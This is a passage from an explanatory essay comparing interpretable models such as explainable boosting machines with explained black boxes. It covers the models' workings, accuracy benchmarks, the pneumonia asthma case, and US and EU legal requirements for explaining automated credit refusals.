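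This is a good answer to the claim that an inexact explanation can never give understanding, but it gives less reason to trust any particular explanation. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, such as at very high pressure, and can avoid using it there. LIME's users usually don't know where its simplifications matter, and its errors can affect what they want to know, such as which feature could change the prediction. Fleisher acknowledges that explanation methods face other difficulties and answers only the in-principle objection.

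### When there is nothing to replace it with

Replacement is hardest for images and text. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so a short list of pixels would not make an image classifier readable. Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. The network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and its prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

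This makes the last step of the calculation readable, but a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and a person can't follow that part. Fleisher notes that many developers find neural networks significantly more accurate in tasks such as visual recognition and translation.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors have a moral duty to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. If a black box would save more patients than any readable model, refusing to use it would also harm patients. But the argument holds only if the black box really is better in practice, and a high test score can't establish that when the data contain a leak.

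Explanations are also needed to examine systems already in use, since someone refused bail by a black box can't wait for a replacement. They can also help during development. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of equipment. A readable model would have revealed this, but Rudin concedes that an explained black box would have too.

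### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is one of the strongest readable models for tables. It uses boosted trees, as XGBoost does, but each tree may use only one feature, or two in a later stage. The prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a starting value, each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{jk}$ is a grid of values for a selected pair of features. Training has two stages:

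1. The algorithm takes the features in turn. For each one, it fits a small tree to the current errors, using only that feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model. It repeats this for many rounds. The sum of all the trees for a feature is its curve.
2. The algorithm then keeps the curves fixed and looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. It splits both features at once, which divides the cases into four groups, and measures how much error this removes. The best pairs each get a grid.

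After training, a thousand trees for age can be combined into one curve that anyone can print and read, and the trees are no longer needed. XGBoost's trees can't be combined in this way because they mix features.

In the fever-and-cough example, the starting value is the average risk of 20. A fever adds 20 and its absence subtracts 20, and the same is true of a cough. The pair adds 20 if the patient has both symptoms or neither, and subtracts 20 otherwise.

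| Patient | Start | Fever | Cough | Pair | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | 80 |
| Fever only | 20 | +20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Cough only | 20 | −20 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | −20 | −20 | +20 | 0 |

The EBM gives the interaction its own column, whereas XGBoost's gain counts it toward the lower split and LIME leaves it out. In the changed model, where a cough adds 10 more points, the starting value and the size of the cough term both rise from 20 to 25, and the fever and pair terms stay the same. Because its second stage splits on both features together, an EBM can also learn the pattern in which exactly one symptom is dangerous, which XGBoost's greedy search misses.

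For a yes-or-no outcome, the same formula as in XGBoost turns $\hat{y}$ into a probability. Here is how an EBM might calculate the risk that a loan applicant will default:

| Term | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | +0.9 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 1 | +0.7 |
| Annual income | $38,000 | +0.2 |
| Length of credit history | 12 years | −0.4 |
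| Income and debt share together | | +0.1 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

A total of −0.5 corresponds to a risk of 38%, so a lender that refuses anyone above 30% would reject this applicant. The table is the calculation itself, so there is no separate explanation that could differ from it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes this as an exact local explanation. The table also shows what would have changed the decision. Without the missed payment, the total would be −1.2 and the risk 23%. To find the effect of a smaller debt share, the lender has to reread two terms, the debt curve and the pair.

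Each part of an EBM with 100 features and 50 feature pairs would be readable, but hardly anyone could keep the whole model in mind. An EBM also can't represent an interaction among three or more features.

### What the curves don't show

Correlated features make the curves harder to interpret. Suppose that risk rises by 2 points per kilogram in the clinic with two scales that almost always agree. Each scale's curve should rise by about 1 point per kilogram, because training takes the features in turn and in small steps. Someone who reads only the first curve would conclude that an extra 10 kg adds 10 points. But a patient who is 10 kg heavier has a higher reading on both scales, so the prediction rises by 20 points.

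Dividing a contribution between correlated features can also hide an important reason. Suppose low income and a high debt-to-income ratio together add 1.0 to an applicant's score, and the curves split this equally. Each contributes 0.5, so a ranked list would put a missed payment that adds 0.7 first, even though income and debt together counted for more. This is a realistic concern, because Caraker and colleagues put the correlation between annual income and the debt-to-income ratio at about 0.7 to 0.85 in typical lending data.

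Like importance scores, the curves describe the model and not the causes of what it predicts.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that Lipton describes comes from a project in the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried. But a program that learned readable rules from the data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The data showed this pattern because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment.

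The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern, which they could have corrected, but they worried that it had also learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had exposed.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using data on 14,199 patients and a model of the same form as an EBM. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here.

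A doctor can also repair a readable model directly by setting the asthma term to zero and leaving the rest of the model alone. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less reliable, because the model could learn the same effect from other features, such as asthma medication.

A readable model may not have been the only way to expose the rule. SHAP values for a black box would probably also have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But with a readable model, doctors can inspect every term, including those for rare conditions, and know that nothing else affects the prediction. They still need to recognise which terms are dangerous, which was unusually easy with the asthma rule.

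### Are readable models as accurate?

*TabArena* tested XGBoost and EBMs on 51 carefully chosen datasets. It rates models on the Elo scale from chess, with a default random forest at 1,000. A model rated 400 points above another should do better on about 91% of datasets.

| Version | XGBoost | EBM | Expected share of wins for XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1,229 | 1,202 | 54% |
| Tuned | 1,409 | 1,236 | 73% |
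| Tuned and combined | 1,446 | 1,292 | 71% |

"Combined" means the researchers averaged models with different settings. XGBoost was clearly better once tuned, even though EBMs had a slight advantage because the one-hour training limit accidentally didn't apply to them.

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. On most of the 30 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the AUCs of the two tuned models differed by about 0.01 or less. All four credit datasets fit this pattern:

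| Credit data | Cases | XGBoost | EBM | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| Home equity loans | 10,459 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| Credit card defaults | 30,000 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.745 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.841 |

On the German data, results varied by more than 0.02 between repetitions, so the gap of 0.010 may be due to chance. The home equity data appear to be those from the FICO contest, and the result agrees with Rudin's account of that contest. The linear model did noticeably worse on the two largest datasets. Rudin says that simple models such as logistic regression usually perform about as well as complex ones once the data are suitably prepared, but *TabArena* did no such preparation by hand. EBMs learn curves automatically, which probably explains much of their lead over the linear model.

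On other tasks, the EBM was far behind. The table shows prediction errors, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | XGBoost | EBM | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from aircraft wings | 1.439 | 1.955 | 36% |
| Protein structure | 3.390 | 4.234 | 25% |
| Health risk in pregnancy | 0.459 | 0.562 | 22% |
| Fake websites | 0.251 | 0.357 | 42% |

Interactions between features are a likely reason. On the website data, the EBM's error was almost the same as a linear model's 0.361, which suggests that its pairwise terms added nothing. The wing and protein data describe physical systems in which several quantities may act together. The problem also appears in the pregnancy data, so a hospital can't assume that a readable model will match a black box without testing it.

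Two other comparisons, both on classification, favour EBMs. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs had the best average rank of six models on 40 datasets, 2.75 against 3.20 for XGBoost. On the 24 real-world datasets among them, the average AUCs of EBMs and XGBoost differed by 0.0001. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that both models predicted heart disease with an AUC of 0.8430. The best alternative, a pretrained network called TabICL, reached 0.8440. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

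XGBoost is no longer the strongest model to compare against, so a model that matches it may not match the best one available. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces a *TabArena* ranking of 99 methods on 38 classification datasets, in which XGBoost with default settings has an average rank of 60. The difference is still small for credit, where no model's AUC was more than 0.005 above the tuned EBM's on the three larger datasets in the original *TabArena* tests.

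Rudin would object that benchmarks like these use fixed datasets and so miss the main advantage of readable models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, Rudin found that different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results, correcting the data and training again improved the predictions much more. The argument is plausible, but this evidence comes from one project, and a team could also use explanations of a black box to find errors in the data.

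### What must a lender tell a refused applicant?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The regulation has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

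The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. *Towards algorithm auditing* reports that companies generally give four at most. Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable.

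For scoring systems, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. An EBM suits this method well because its terms are already points for each factor. In the loan example, the notice would list the debt share first, then the missed payment, then income. EBM terms normally measure the difference from the average case in the training data, so the lender may have to adjust them if its applicants differ from its past borrowers.

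SHAP values extend the same idea to black boxes. If a model only adds up curves and its features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its contribution minus the average contribution. This is the commentary's comparison with all applicants. For XGBoost, SHAP values also have to divide the interactions among the features. The commentary accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, but it doesn't say whether SHAP values for a model with interactions qualify. XGBoost's gain ranking can't meet the requirement because it is the same for every applicant. LIME is risky because a new set of random copies can change the reasons it lists.

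Retraining a credit model can also change the main reason for a refusal. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, the main reason switches between income and the debt-to-income ratio when only the random seed changes. They call a notice based on one such model a coin flip. But Regulation B requires the reasons for the decision the lender actually made, so a faithful account of the model in use may be lawful even if another model would have had a different main reason. An average over many retrained models would therefore be a poor basis for the notice unless the lender also used that average to decide. Either way, the applicant has a reasonable complaint, because the advice they take from the notice may be out of date after the next update.

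The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their own view and have a person review the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant if the assessment was automated.

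The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that the law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit score. It ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to her data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

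Publishing a readable model would not alone satisfy EU law, because the lender must still explain the individual result in plain language. A counterfactual explanation could meet much of this requirement, and a lender can produce one for a black box by rerunning the model with different input values. Unlike a LIME coefficient, it would be exactly true of the model. An EBM makes counterfactuals easier to find and check, because the lender can read the effect of a change from the model's curves and pairwise terms.

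Both legal systems thus allow black boxes, but they make the lender responsible for the accuracy of its explanations. Because the models differ so little in accuracy on the credit data, a readable one seems the better default, though a lender with millions of loans might still find a gain of 0.002 in AUC valuable. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists EBMs and also a compromise, boosted trees constrained so that the predicted risk can move in only one direction as a feature rises. Nobody could read such a model in full, but an applicant could be certain that paying off debt, with everything else unchanged, would never raise their predicted risk.
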